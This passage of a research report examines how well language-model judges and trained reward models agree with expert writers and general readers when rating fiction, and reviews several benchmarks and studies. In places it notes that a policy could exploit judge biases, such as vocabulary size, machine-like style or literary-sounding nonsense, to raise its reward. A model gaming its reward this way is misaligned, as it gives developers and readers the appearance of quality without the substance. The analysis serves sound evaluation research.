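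Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well and were organised and easy to follow. Expert writers gave longer reasons, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay judges, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' motives, imagery and sentence rhythm, and they marked passages down for repetition and for explaining too much.

Sometimes experts and lay judges noticed the same quality but disagreed about whether it was good. In one pair, an expert praised the second passage for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a lay judge found its conversational style hard to follow and preferred the simpler language of the first. Another lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. A language model judge prompted to reward clarity would probably agree with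 the lay readers rather than the experts on such pairs. The division isn't absolute, though, as one expert writer worried in the interviews about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

### Short stories by 60 models and 60 people

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, found that language model judges agreed with the non-experts rather than the experts. Sixty models and 60 people each wrote stories of about five sentences that had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The researchers kept 431 stories after removing unsuitable entries.

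Two research assistants rated all the stories for creativity on a five-point scale. They were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, so they were less specialised than the MFA writers. A separate group of 96 non-experts from Prolific rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated all the stories.

| Raters | Mean creativity, human stories | Mean creativity, model stories | Reliability within the group, across all questions |
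|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| Three model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 0.86 to 0.94, except 0.43 on guessing authorship |

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how consistently raters score the same items, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. The three model judges were very consistent with each other on creativity but had the opposite preference to the trained raters, so consistency among the judges did not ensure agreement with trained raters. Like the non-experts, the judges favoured the model stories, but by 1.85 points compared with the non-experts' 1.2.

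Ismayilzada and colleagues then tested which measurable features predicted the ratings. The trained raters gave higher scores to stories that differed in meaning from others written for the same three words. Non-experts and model judges gave such stories lower scores, and the best predictor of a higher score from them was the number of unique words. A policy could easily exploit that preference by using a larger vocabulary and writing longer stories.

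Some of the gap between the groups may come from how much they read. The trained raters read all 431 stories, while the non-experts averaged about 14 each. The models reused themes and phrases heavily. For example, "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories. Someone who has read hundreds of these stories will notice the repetition in a story that may seem fresh to someone who has read only a few. The study didn't test this explanation, but it matters for training because a judge that is given one prompt at a time can't detect that the policy is writing the same story for every user.

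The trained raters' scores also have limits. The raters didn't know who had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered their ratings of the models' stories. The 60 models included several very small ones, and five sentences leave little room for plot or character. The result is strong evidence that rater groups can disagree about which stories are better, not just by how much, but it is weaker evidence about how expert writers would rate stories from current models.

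### The readers behind the 2026 headlines

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that people can't distinguish AI stories from human ones and rate the AI stories more highly (for example, The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, 2026). They were reporting on *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. Its readers were adults recruited on Prolific, much like the general readers in the studies above.

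In the main experiment, each person read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Half of the readers were told that a human had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. The preprint reports 1,498 participants, but *AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*, a news report reposted on a writers' forum, gives 1,682 for the published version. The news report also says there were only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, on similar themes. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

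With so many readers, the average ratings of these six stories are probably quite accurate. But six stories are too few to show how AI fiction compares with human fiction in general, since one weak human story could account for much of the difference. Each person read only one story, so the design also can't show how often two readers would choose the same story from a pair.

The Star reports that these readers could not tell the human stories from the AI ones. But the non-experts in the 60-model study guessed correctly 81% of the time, so detection depends heavily on the stories and the models. Readers gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the story, so raters should never learn where a draft came from.

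Other public tests point the same way:

- The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, half of them by established authors and half by AI. The 964 voters preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.
- More than 86,000 people took a *New York Times* quiz that compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report.
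- Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by Alberto Moravia. The AI stories did slightly better. Farrell found no significant link between preference and the readers' background, but only a very strong link would show up among 20 people.

These results come mostly from general readers, many of them self-selected. They are consistent with the slight preference for prompted models among the 516 general readers and don't contradict the opposite preference among expert writers.

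### Crowd and expert ratings of the same summaries

The clearest case of crowd workers failing to match experts comes from news summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,600 summaries that five crowd workers and three people with a background in summarisation research had each scored from 1 to 5. For each criterion, the first column below uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare the median crowd score with the median expert score. The second compares each expert's score with the median of the other two.

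| Criterion | Crowd and experts | One expert and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | 0.57 |

The crowd workers gave similar scores on all four criteria, as if they were rating one general impression. The experts mostly scored the criteria as two pairs, coherence with relevance and consistency with fluency.

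Alpha falls when raters use the scale differently, so these figures probably understate how well the crowd could choose between two summaries. The experts gave most summaries a 5 for fluency, for instance, while the crowd's most common score was 4. One of Haldar and colleagues' judges, Gemma 3, had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts on fluency, yet it ranked the summaries in a modestly similar order to theirs. As with the constant offset discussed earlier, group-relative training would remove part of this disagreement.

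Whether Gemma 3 passed a test of agreement with humans would still depend on the choice of raters. On consistency, its alpha was 0.65 with the experts and about −0.32 with the crowd. The judges in the short-story study were instead closer to the non-experts, so a developer can't assume which group a judge will resemble.

### Whose taste should the model learn?

Expert writers are useful as raters because they read closely, can point to the lines that changed their minds, and notice clichés that a model repeats across thousands of stories. They also agree with each other often enough for a judge to learn their standard. General readers disagree so much on a single pair of texts that a reward built on their votes would mostly teach broad preferences, such as for smooth and simple prose.

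The argument for using general readers is that most people who read fiction have no degree in writing, and a model that serves them should write what they enjoy. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books. Their expert panel was a narrow group of 28 people aged 25 to 35 who lived in the US and had mostly trained in similar programmes. The experts' high agreement may partly reflect what those programmes teach. Agreement within a group doesn't show that the group has the right standard, since the crowd workers in the summary study also agreed with each other (alpha of 0.49 in the original analysis).

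Low agreement among general readers may also conceal strong preferences. If half of them love ornate sentences and the other half dislike them just as much, their votes would cancel out, and a judge trained on the average would learn to ignore ornate sentences even though every reader cares about them. Choosing raters from a narrower group, such as regular readers of romance or hard science fiction, or training a separate judge for each taste would then be better.

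For a general fiction model, expert writers seem the safer first choice. Experts chose the model's passages 27% of the time when the model was prompted and 58% when it was fine-tuned, while general readers chose them 57% and 70% of the time. General readers therefore liked the fine-tuned passages that experts preferred, but they also slightly preferred the prompted passages, which experts clearly rejected. This is only one experiment, and the improvement came from training on published books rather than on expert votes. A developer building for a particular audience should still give priority to that audience's judgments.

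### Collecting the ratings

The developer should name the target group precisely enough for someone else to recruit it, because "human raters" could mean MFA graduates or people who answer surveys for $15 an hour. Existing labels, such as experts' answers to Torrance-based creativity tests or votes on Reddit, can save money if they come from the target group.

Raters should compare drafts from the model that will be trained. If a person wrote one text and a model wrote the other, a judge can score well just by recognising the source. Using drafts from a single model removes that shortcut, and people will probably also agree with each other less.

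Each pair needs several ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. Using the kappas for prompted models as a rough substitute for r, three expert writers reach 0.68 and five general readers reach 0.30. About 24 general readers would be needed to match the reliability of the three experts. More votes would give a better measure of what general readers like, but wouldn't bring that measure closer to expert taste.

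General readers may not be cheaper than expert writers. The expert writers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, so three expert ratings of a pair cost $22.50. At $15 an hour, 24 ratings from general readers would cost $30, assuming for illustration that each takes five minutes. Collecting three expert ratings for each of 200 pairs would cost $4,500 and would measure human-human agreement with a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

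The developer should publish the agreement between human raters next to the judge's result, along with the number of raters, how ties were treated, and whether the raters discussed their ratings. Without these details, an agreement figure can be hard to interpret. In the summary data, the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they corrected their ratings in a second round. The fairest comparison is to set one rater aside and check how often that rater and the judge each match the remaining raters on the same pairs.

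## Testing judges against expert writers

Off-the-shelf judges agree with expert writers much less often than they agree with human raters on chat. On some datasets they do worse than guessing, apparently in large part because they give higher ratings to prose that sounds like a language model's. Small reward models trained on expert edits do better, picking the text experts prefer roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time.

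### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the problem. It builds on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score people on how many ideas they produce, how varied and unusual the ideas are, and how much detail they contain. Eight creative writing experts suggested 126 ways to apply these four dimensions to a finished story, and the researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no tests. The tests include whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés, and whether it has subtext.

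Ten new experts, including creative writing teachers, literary agents and writers with MFAs, applied the tests to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more of similar length, working from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. For each story, three experts applied all 14 tests and explained every answer.

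The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41. They agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

The same three models then assessed the stories using the tests. Each received the story, an explanation of the test, and an instruction to list the relevant evidence before answering. Their average kappas with the experts' majority answers were 0.035 for GPT-4, 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and −0.006 for Claude, which is no better than chance.

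These results are worse than they look, because the stories were easy to tell apart. Based on the published pass rates, a rule that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed all the others would have an average kappa of about 0.55 with a single expert. That is higher than the experts' agreement with each other. The experts' agreement could therefore come largely from the gap between professional and machine stories, and the models failed to detect even that gap.

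The yes-or-no format may have understated the models' ability to judge stories. Several of their kappas are exactly 0, the value an assessor gets by giving every story the same answer. A judge too lenient to fail any story could still pick the better of two. When later judges compared pairs of these stories, GPT-4o chose the experts' preferred story 56% of the time and OpenAI's o3 chose it 85% of the time.

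### The Writing Quality Benchmark

Those pairwise results come from the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled from five existing datasets for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). It has 4,729 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair marked as preferred. Experts labeled four of the datasets, and the fifth uses Chatbot Arena votes, so the same judges can be compared with both experts and the crowd.

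LAMP, one of the expert datasets, contains machine-written paragraphs and edited versions of them. Style Mimic pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by MFA students. In the table, Skywork is a general-purpose reward model and Pangram is the AI-text detector from the MFA study. The last column shows the best reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits. Random guessing would score 50%.

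| Dataset (source of labels) | Pairs | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | Skywork | Pangram | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror, human against machine (experts) | 1,120 | 7.5% | 25.8% | 67.7% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| *Art or Artifice?* stories (experts) | 144 | 56.2% | 67.4% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| LAMP, drafts and edited versions (experts) | 1,206 | 37.8% | 39.8% | 41.4% | 54.2% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
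| Style Mimic, human against human (experts) | 300 | 47.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 34.0% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, machine against machine (crowd) | 1,959 | 55.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Mean of the five datasets | | 40.9% | 51.7% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

A judge can average near 50% without guessing. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o systematically erred by choosing the machine text in 92.5% of pairs. Reversing its verdicts would make it highly accurate on that dataset. The mean of 51.7% for o1 also combines results well above and well below chance.

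Synthetic Mirror is better read as a test of whether a judge prefers human text than of whether it can tell good writing from bad. Pangram, which only detects machine text, scored 100% on it, so the human text must be the labelled winner in essentially every pair. In the blind comparisons with MFA writers, however, experts chose the human passage over a prompted model's only 73% of the time.

The Arena row shows how much the choice of raters matters. The off-the-shelf judges matched the crowd 55% to 60% of the time, while the reward model trained on expert edits was close to guessing. It learned to value something expert writers care about but Arena voters mostly don't reward, which fits the disagreement between experts and lay readers. Noise in the single votes also limits how often any judge can match them.

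Simple remedies helped only a little. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's mean from 40.9% to 54.3%, and more examples didn't raise it further. Reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably help either, as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.0%. o3 did better, and since it dates from April 2025, current models may do better still.

### Do judges prefer machine-like prose?

In one of the paper's examples, a model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version. Ernaux describes the mirrored walls, the bad food and the resentment of customers who weren't chic enough. In the model's version, the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version and praised its emotional depth. Expert writers often mark a passage down for explaining its meaning in this way.

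LAMP is better evidence than single examples or Synthetic Mirror, because the two texts in each pair answer the same instruction and often differ only in the editing. About 60% of the time, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each chose the version that experts rejected. Differences in plot or subject can't explain much of that. The judges seem to like some of the habits that expert editors remove, such as clichés, ornate phrasing and unnecessary explanation.

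The preference also appears in academic writing. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. They ranked the human drafts first, and machine drafts won only 23% of the comparisons with human drafts that had a winner. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model acting as judge, rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490 on a chess-style scale. The researchers' ratings were 1669 and 1449, respectively.

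Two experts agreed on which review was more useful overall 86% of the time, two judges agreed 75% of the time, and the judge agreed with experts 61% of the time. Scoring explains part of the judge's lower agreement with experts, since the judge had to pick a winner and got half credit whenever the experts didn't pick one. But the agreement between judges suggests that they share the same preferences.

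The judge and the experts disagree almost entirely about where the human drafts rank. They put the nine machine systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 calculated from the published ratings. Including the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64 by the same calculation, and the paper itself reports 0.467. A judge can therefore rank machine systems well even if it is badly wrong about human writing.

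That is partly reassuring for reinforcement learning, because every draft in a group comes from the policy, so a uniform bonus for machine text would cancel out. But some drafts will sound more machine-like than others, and the LAMP results suggest that the judge will often reward the wrong ones, which would move the policy towards the style that expert writers dislike.

Judges apparently favour the style of machine-written text, not machine authorship itself. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of 556 people and 13 models, found that both groups favour text labelled as human. Hiding who wrote each text therefore won't remove a preference for the style.

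The preference also varies by judge. Skywork chose the human text in 90% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs and o3 in 68%, far more often than GPT-4o. Both still did poorly on LAMP, where the differences are smaller.

### Literary-sounding nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how far surface style can mislead a judge. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig began with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then added words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. Heilig repeatedly asked GPT models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality.

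The models consistently rated the nonsense higher. They gave high ratings to one extreme version that included the phrases "eschaton pooling in existential void" and "Photons whispering prayers". This happened with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even with reasoning turned on.

The experts in the *Art or Artifice?* study complained about the same kind of writing. One described machine sentences that look like figurative language but don't mean anything. This is an example of an exploitable error, because a policy could learn to write such sentences to raise its reward. The error would be hard to notice, since a second judge might share the preference for them.

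Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and Heilig suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, that training did little to solve the general problem, because new phrases still worked on later models. During reinforcement learning, a policy would also try new phrases, far more than a researcher could.

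Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, replied that people may not be so different, since almost any form of reasoning has blind spots. That is a fair objection to calling the models uniquely irrational. Some human readers are also impressed by obscure prose, and having people rate the same sentences would show how many. But if a developer wants the reward to match the judgment of expert writers, these errors still make it inaccurate, even if other people share them.

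### Disagreement that machine style doesn't explain

A preference for machine-like prose can't be the whole problem, because GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance on Style Mimic, where people wrote both passages. o1 and o3 did much better, at 68% to 69%, about the same as the reward model trained on expert edits. However, o1 and o3 may have recognised some of the passages by famous authors, which would make the task easier than judging new fiction. Two other benchmarks, LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench, match the stories in each pair to reduce the shortcuts available to judges.

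Judges do better when human-written texts differ greatly in quality. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had a DeepSeek reasoning model sort 30 texts into six levels of quality, from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts. It placed 79.3% of them correctly on average, compared with about 17% for guessing. Recognising the classics may have helped it too.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven judges with the average ratings of five human annotators on short Persian literary texts, many only one sentence long. They made the comparison separately for 100 texts by humans and 100 by GPT-3.5. The judges agreed with people much less on attractiveness, where the average correlation was 0.07, than on originality, where it was about 0.40. For overall creativity, the average correlation was 0.34 on the human texts and 0.20 on the GPT-3.5 texts.

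The study calculated these correlations within each source, so a general bias toward machine text can't explain why they are low. Adding examples, taking a majority vote among judges, or having models debate the scores did not consistently improve the results. For originality, fluency and elaboration, simple measures such as word variety did about as well as the best judge.

Judges have also done poorly on marketing copy. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing and advertising professionals compared 11,012 pairs of insights and campaign ideas by 16 models. Three judges compared the same pairs, each using three different prompts. Each combination of judge, prompt and one of three kinds of task gave a rank correlation between the judge's ranking of the models and the professionals' ranking. These 27 correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 were 0.35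 or lower.

This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the professionals found little difference between the models. The top model beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly, each model received about 460 for each kind of task, so its rating has a standard error of roughly 0.09 on the benchmark's scale. With 16 equally good models, chance alone would put the highest and lowest ratings about 0.3 apart. That is close to the gaps Bhat and colleagues found, so even an excellent judge would struggle to reproduce the professionals' ranking.

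Bhat and colleagues also gave the models Torrance-style tasks, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. GPT-4o's originality scores on three of the tasks correlated at only 0.13 to 0.33 with the professionals' overall ranking. A high score on a general creativity test is therefore weak evidence that professionals will like a model's work.

### Learning from expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their reward models on LAMP, a dataset of 1,282 pairs. Each pair has a machine-written paragraph and an expert writer's edited version. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and cover both fiction and non-fiction. The experts made about eight edits to each paragraph and scored it from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

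Edits are useful training data because the original and edited versions share most of their content. If someone prefers one story to another, the reason could be the plot, the length or a single good line. An edit shows the model which phrases an expert would change and what a better version looks like.

The researchers used 1,000 of the pairs for training. They trained models to predict which version in a pair was better, or to predict the score of a single version. They showed each pair in both orders so that the order gave no clue to the better version. ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it, got the best result when trained on both tasks. It beat versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, although adding explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the training data raised one Llama version from 57.6% to 70.2%.

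The near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror raises the mean a lot, to 74.3%. Weighting the datasets by their number of pairs would give about 70%. The 72.6% on held-out LAMP data better shows how the model handles machine drafts, and it is more than 30 points above the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Pangram, which detects machine text, scored only 56.5% on the same data, so the reward model must have learned more than detection.

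Training can still teach the judge to reward prose simply for sounding human. For a later analysis, Chakrabarty and colleagues added to the training data 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. The new version gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and gave various language models medians of 4.8 to 6.6 when their prompts had little detail. Some of that gap came from the scores assigned in training. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to sound less like a model without telling a better story.

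### The test with nine writers

Nine writers from leading MFA programmes then tested whether the reward model could choose among machine-written texts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For each draft, a model trained on the LAMP edits wrote 20 revisions, and the reward model scored them all. Without seeing the scores, three of the writers then ranked the original draft, the highest-scoring revision and a revision chosen at random from those that scored at least as high as the draft.

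The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original. The writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point.

This test is closer to reinforcement learning than most of the benchmark, because the reward model had to choose among versions of one machine draft. The 66% is therefore a better estimate than the 74% of how well it would judge a policy's drafts, although only part of the test was fiction. Some of the remaining 34% must reflect disagreement among the writers, since even MFA-trained raters in the earlier study chose the same passage only about 77% to 84% of the time.

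A single writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. To keep group-relative training from magnifying the unreliable small differences, a developer could skip prompts where all the drafts have similar scores, or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

### Training a judge on one person's ratings

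Since even experts disagree, another option is to train a judge for each person. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with 720 expert answers from five of the 14 *Art or Artifice?* tests.

The method uses two models. The first predicts an expert's yes or no answer from the story, the question and a label for the expert, then predicts it again with the expert's written explanation in place of the label. The difference between the two predictions, called a "curiosity score", measures the effect of the explanation. The second model predicts the expert's answer from this score, the story and the question.

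The predictions correlated with the experts' answers at 0.52 to 0.61, depending on model size. GPT-5's correlation was 0.24 after it was shown one example of the expert's judgments. Kappas were 0.11 to 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning that also taught the model to write explanations, and 0.36 to 0.43 for the new method.

There are good reasons to doubt that the improvement comes from learning personal taste. The published formula for the curiosity score requires the expert's explanation of the answer the model is trying to predict. An explanation that complains about clichés gives away the answer to a question about clichés, and a judge scoring a new draft wouldn't have such an explanation. The method also uses only three expert labels, although ten experts rated the stories, so one label may cover several people.

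The simple rule from earlier, passing every *New Yorker* story and failing the rest, would give a kappa of about 0.6 on these five tests, well above the personalised judge's 0.43. A convincing test would use new stories from a single source and give the judge only the story and the rater's past ratings.

Personalisation may still work with better data. *LitReview Arena* provides some indirect support, though for a group of experts rather than an individual. It showed the judge earlier expert verdicts on reviews with a similar topic or structure, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The judge's rank correlation with experts rose from 0.467 to 0.792, a larger gain than from the same number of random examples. Much of the gain could come from the judge learning to rate human drafts more highly, which wouldn't help it judge a policy's own drafts.

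A personal judge, matched to one editor's taste, would also narrow what the policy learns. That could be ideal for a magazine or a novelist who wants a writing assistant. The developer of a general fiction model would probably do better to collect edits from many expert writers and check the judge against each writer separately.

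## Testing judges on matched pairs of stories

When researchers match pairs of stories so that length and obvious mistakes are little help in predicting which one people prefer, the best off-the-shelf judges pick the human favourite 64% to 73% of the time, and many do little better than guessing. Trained reward models have reached 78% and 82%, but neither result has carried over well to other stories.

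### What matching removes

In one large collection of Reddit stories, a judge that always picked the longer of two stories would have picked the more popular one 65% of the time. Some language models score lower than that once the lengths are balanced.

A judge can also pick the winning story by spotting grammar mistakes or ignored instructions in the other one, and it will score well if many of the losing stories have these flaws. But a modern policy rarely makes such mistakes, so that score is a poor guide to how well the judge would rank the policy's drafts.

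Some stories also win because they were posted early and had longer to collect votes. The judge can't see when a story was posted, but these wins make some of the test's labels wrong, and a reward model trained on those labels may learn to favour stories written in a hurry.

Researchers can control for length by pairing texts of similar length, or by balancing the whole set so that the longer text wins half the time. In a balanced set, always picking the longer text scores only 50%, but the overall score can still hide a judge's preference for length. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of the pairs where the winner is longer and 61% of the pairs where it is shorter. It scores 73% overall, the same as a judge with no length preference that is right on 73% of each half. Reporting accuracy separately for the two halves would reveal the bias without requiring any more judgments.

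### LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers. One user posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like.

The researchers kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and at least 50 words, and dropped very long ones. They then paired stories written for the same prompt, subject to three conditions:

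- The vote counts had to differ by at least 25%.
- The story with more votes had to be the later one, so a head start can't explain its win.
- The longer story had to win about as often as the shorter one. The researchers removed pairs until this was true for small and large differences in length.

This left 2,480 test pairs, from stories posted since January 2023 that average 550 words, and 43,827 training pairs from older stories.

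Filtering the training data helped more than adding to it. Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on less filtered versions of the training set and tested them on the balanced pairs. With 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that took account of posting time but not length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually chose the longer story. The filtered set gave better results than either, though it was much smaller.

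The labels are still noisy, because a story with 14 votes can count as the winner over one with 10, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. The labels also reflect what Reddit readers enjoy. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. Grammar mistakes didn't usually distinguish winners from losers.

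Ten off-the-shelf judges compared the test pairs in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0% and GPT-4.1 at 70.2%. Small open models did worse, with Llama-3.1-8B at 58.1%. The average was 66.9%.

After training on the 43,827 pairs, a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 78%. A generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text instead of giving a score, did about as well.

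Fein and colleagues also tested the Llama reward model on new stories, which is closer to what a reward model has to do in training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six online readers in the US and UK compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 readers per pair. They preferred the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the lower-scored one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance.

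Excluding the remaining 2%, the reward model agreed with readers 58% of the time, 20 points below its test score. Part of the drop must come from disagreement among the readers. If they disagreed as much as the general readers who compared prompted models with MFA writers, no judge could have matched more than about 66% of their choices. But these pairs should have been easier to judge than the drafts in a training group, because each pair consisted of the reward model's top and bottom choices out of 64.

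### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which uses text written by language models instead of Reddit users. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15% with serious grammar mistakes, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven evaluators from a professional annotation service, who had passed a writing test and completed eight hours of training, then scored responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Four evaluators worked on the English texts and seven on the Chinese.

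A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text, the two texts' scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths weren't too different. The first condition is weak, because at least two evaluators must agree whenever all three pick a side. The score gap does more to select clear cases. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

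The pairs are only loosely matched for length. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that preferred longer texts might therefore have beaten chance.

The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Fourteen off-the-shelf judges matched the evaluators 53.9% of the time on average. Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best English result, 68.7%. ByteDance makes that model and employs several of the benchmark's creators. OpenAI's o3, the best off-the-shelf judge on the Writing Quality Benchmark, scored 48.1% in English.

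These averages cover much more than fiction, including résumés, product manuals and advertisements. On fiction alone, the published results average 53% in English and 66% in Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80.2% on the Chinese stories. The same 14 judges evaluated both languages, so the 13-point difference comes from the texts, the evaluators or the models' command of each language. This difference is a good reason not to treat 54% as a general estimate for fiction.

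Ying and colleagues also report that scores vary widely between genres, and conclude that the models rely on fragile, genre-specific rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. But some genres have very few pairs. Judging by the percentages, there are about 25 for English poetry, 23 for English scripts and 11 for Chinese poetry. One reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another's 81.8% therefore correspond to two and nine correct answers.

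On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, so chance doesn't fully explain the low scores. The judges probably share a preference that the evaluators didn't have. On the Chinese scripts, 13 of the 14 scored above 50%, so the judges aren't bad at scripts in general.

### LongJudgeBench and newer judges

Chen and colleagues included 263 of these pairs, in both languages, in LongJudgeBench, their benchmark for judging long texts. They tested newer judges with a plain prompt and with a rubric, showing each pair in both orders.

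| Judge | Plain prompt | With a rubric | Verdict changed when the order was swapped | Estimated accuracy when it didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
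| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

With 263 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of up to three percentage points, so most of the differences between judges ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

How ties were scored could also matter. Chen and colleagues removed pairs that the evaluators had scored equally and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human preference exactly. A judge that called a tie would get no credit, whereas many other studies would give it half. Chen and colleagues don't say in their published description whether the judges could call a tie. If they could, this scoring would understate the ability of a judge that called ties when unsure.

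A judge that changes its verdict with the order of the stories is right once and wrong once on that pair, so it gets half credit. The last column gives the resulting estimate of each judge's accuracy on the other pairs, assuming no ties or failed answers. For GPT-5.2, this is (52.7% − 0.5 × 46.0%) / 54.0%, or about 55%. Sensitivity to order therefore isn't its main problem, because it barely beat chance even when its verdict was stable. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge and still did poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict with the order on most pairs but was right about 72% of the time on the rest. Recording conflicting verdicts as ties would suit such a judge, though the policy would learn from only 38% of the comparisons.

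There seem to be no published results on these benchmarks for general-purpose judges released in the second half of 2026. Current models may do better, but newer models don't reliably score higher here. GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen3-32B, which is much smaller and older.

### Why one benchmark gives 73% and the other 54%

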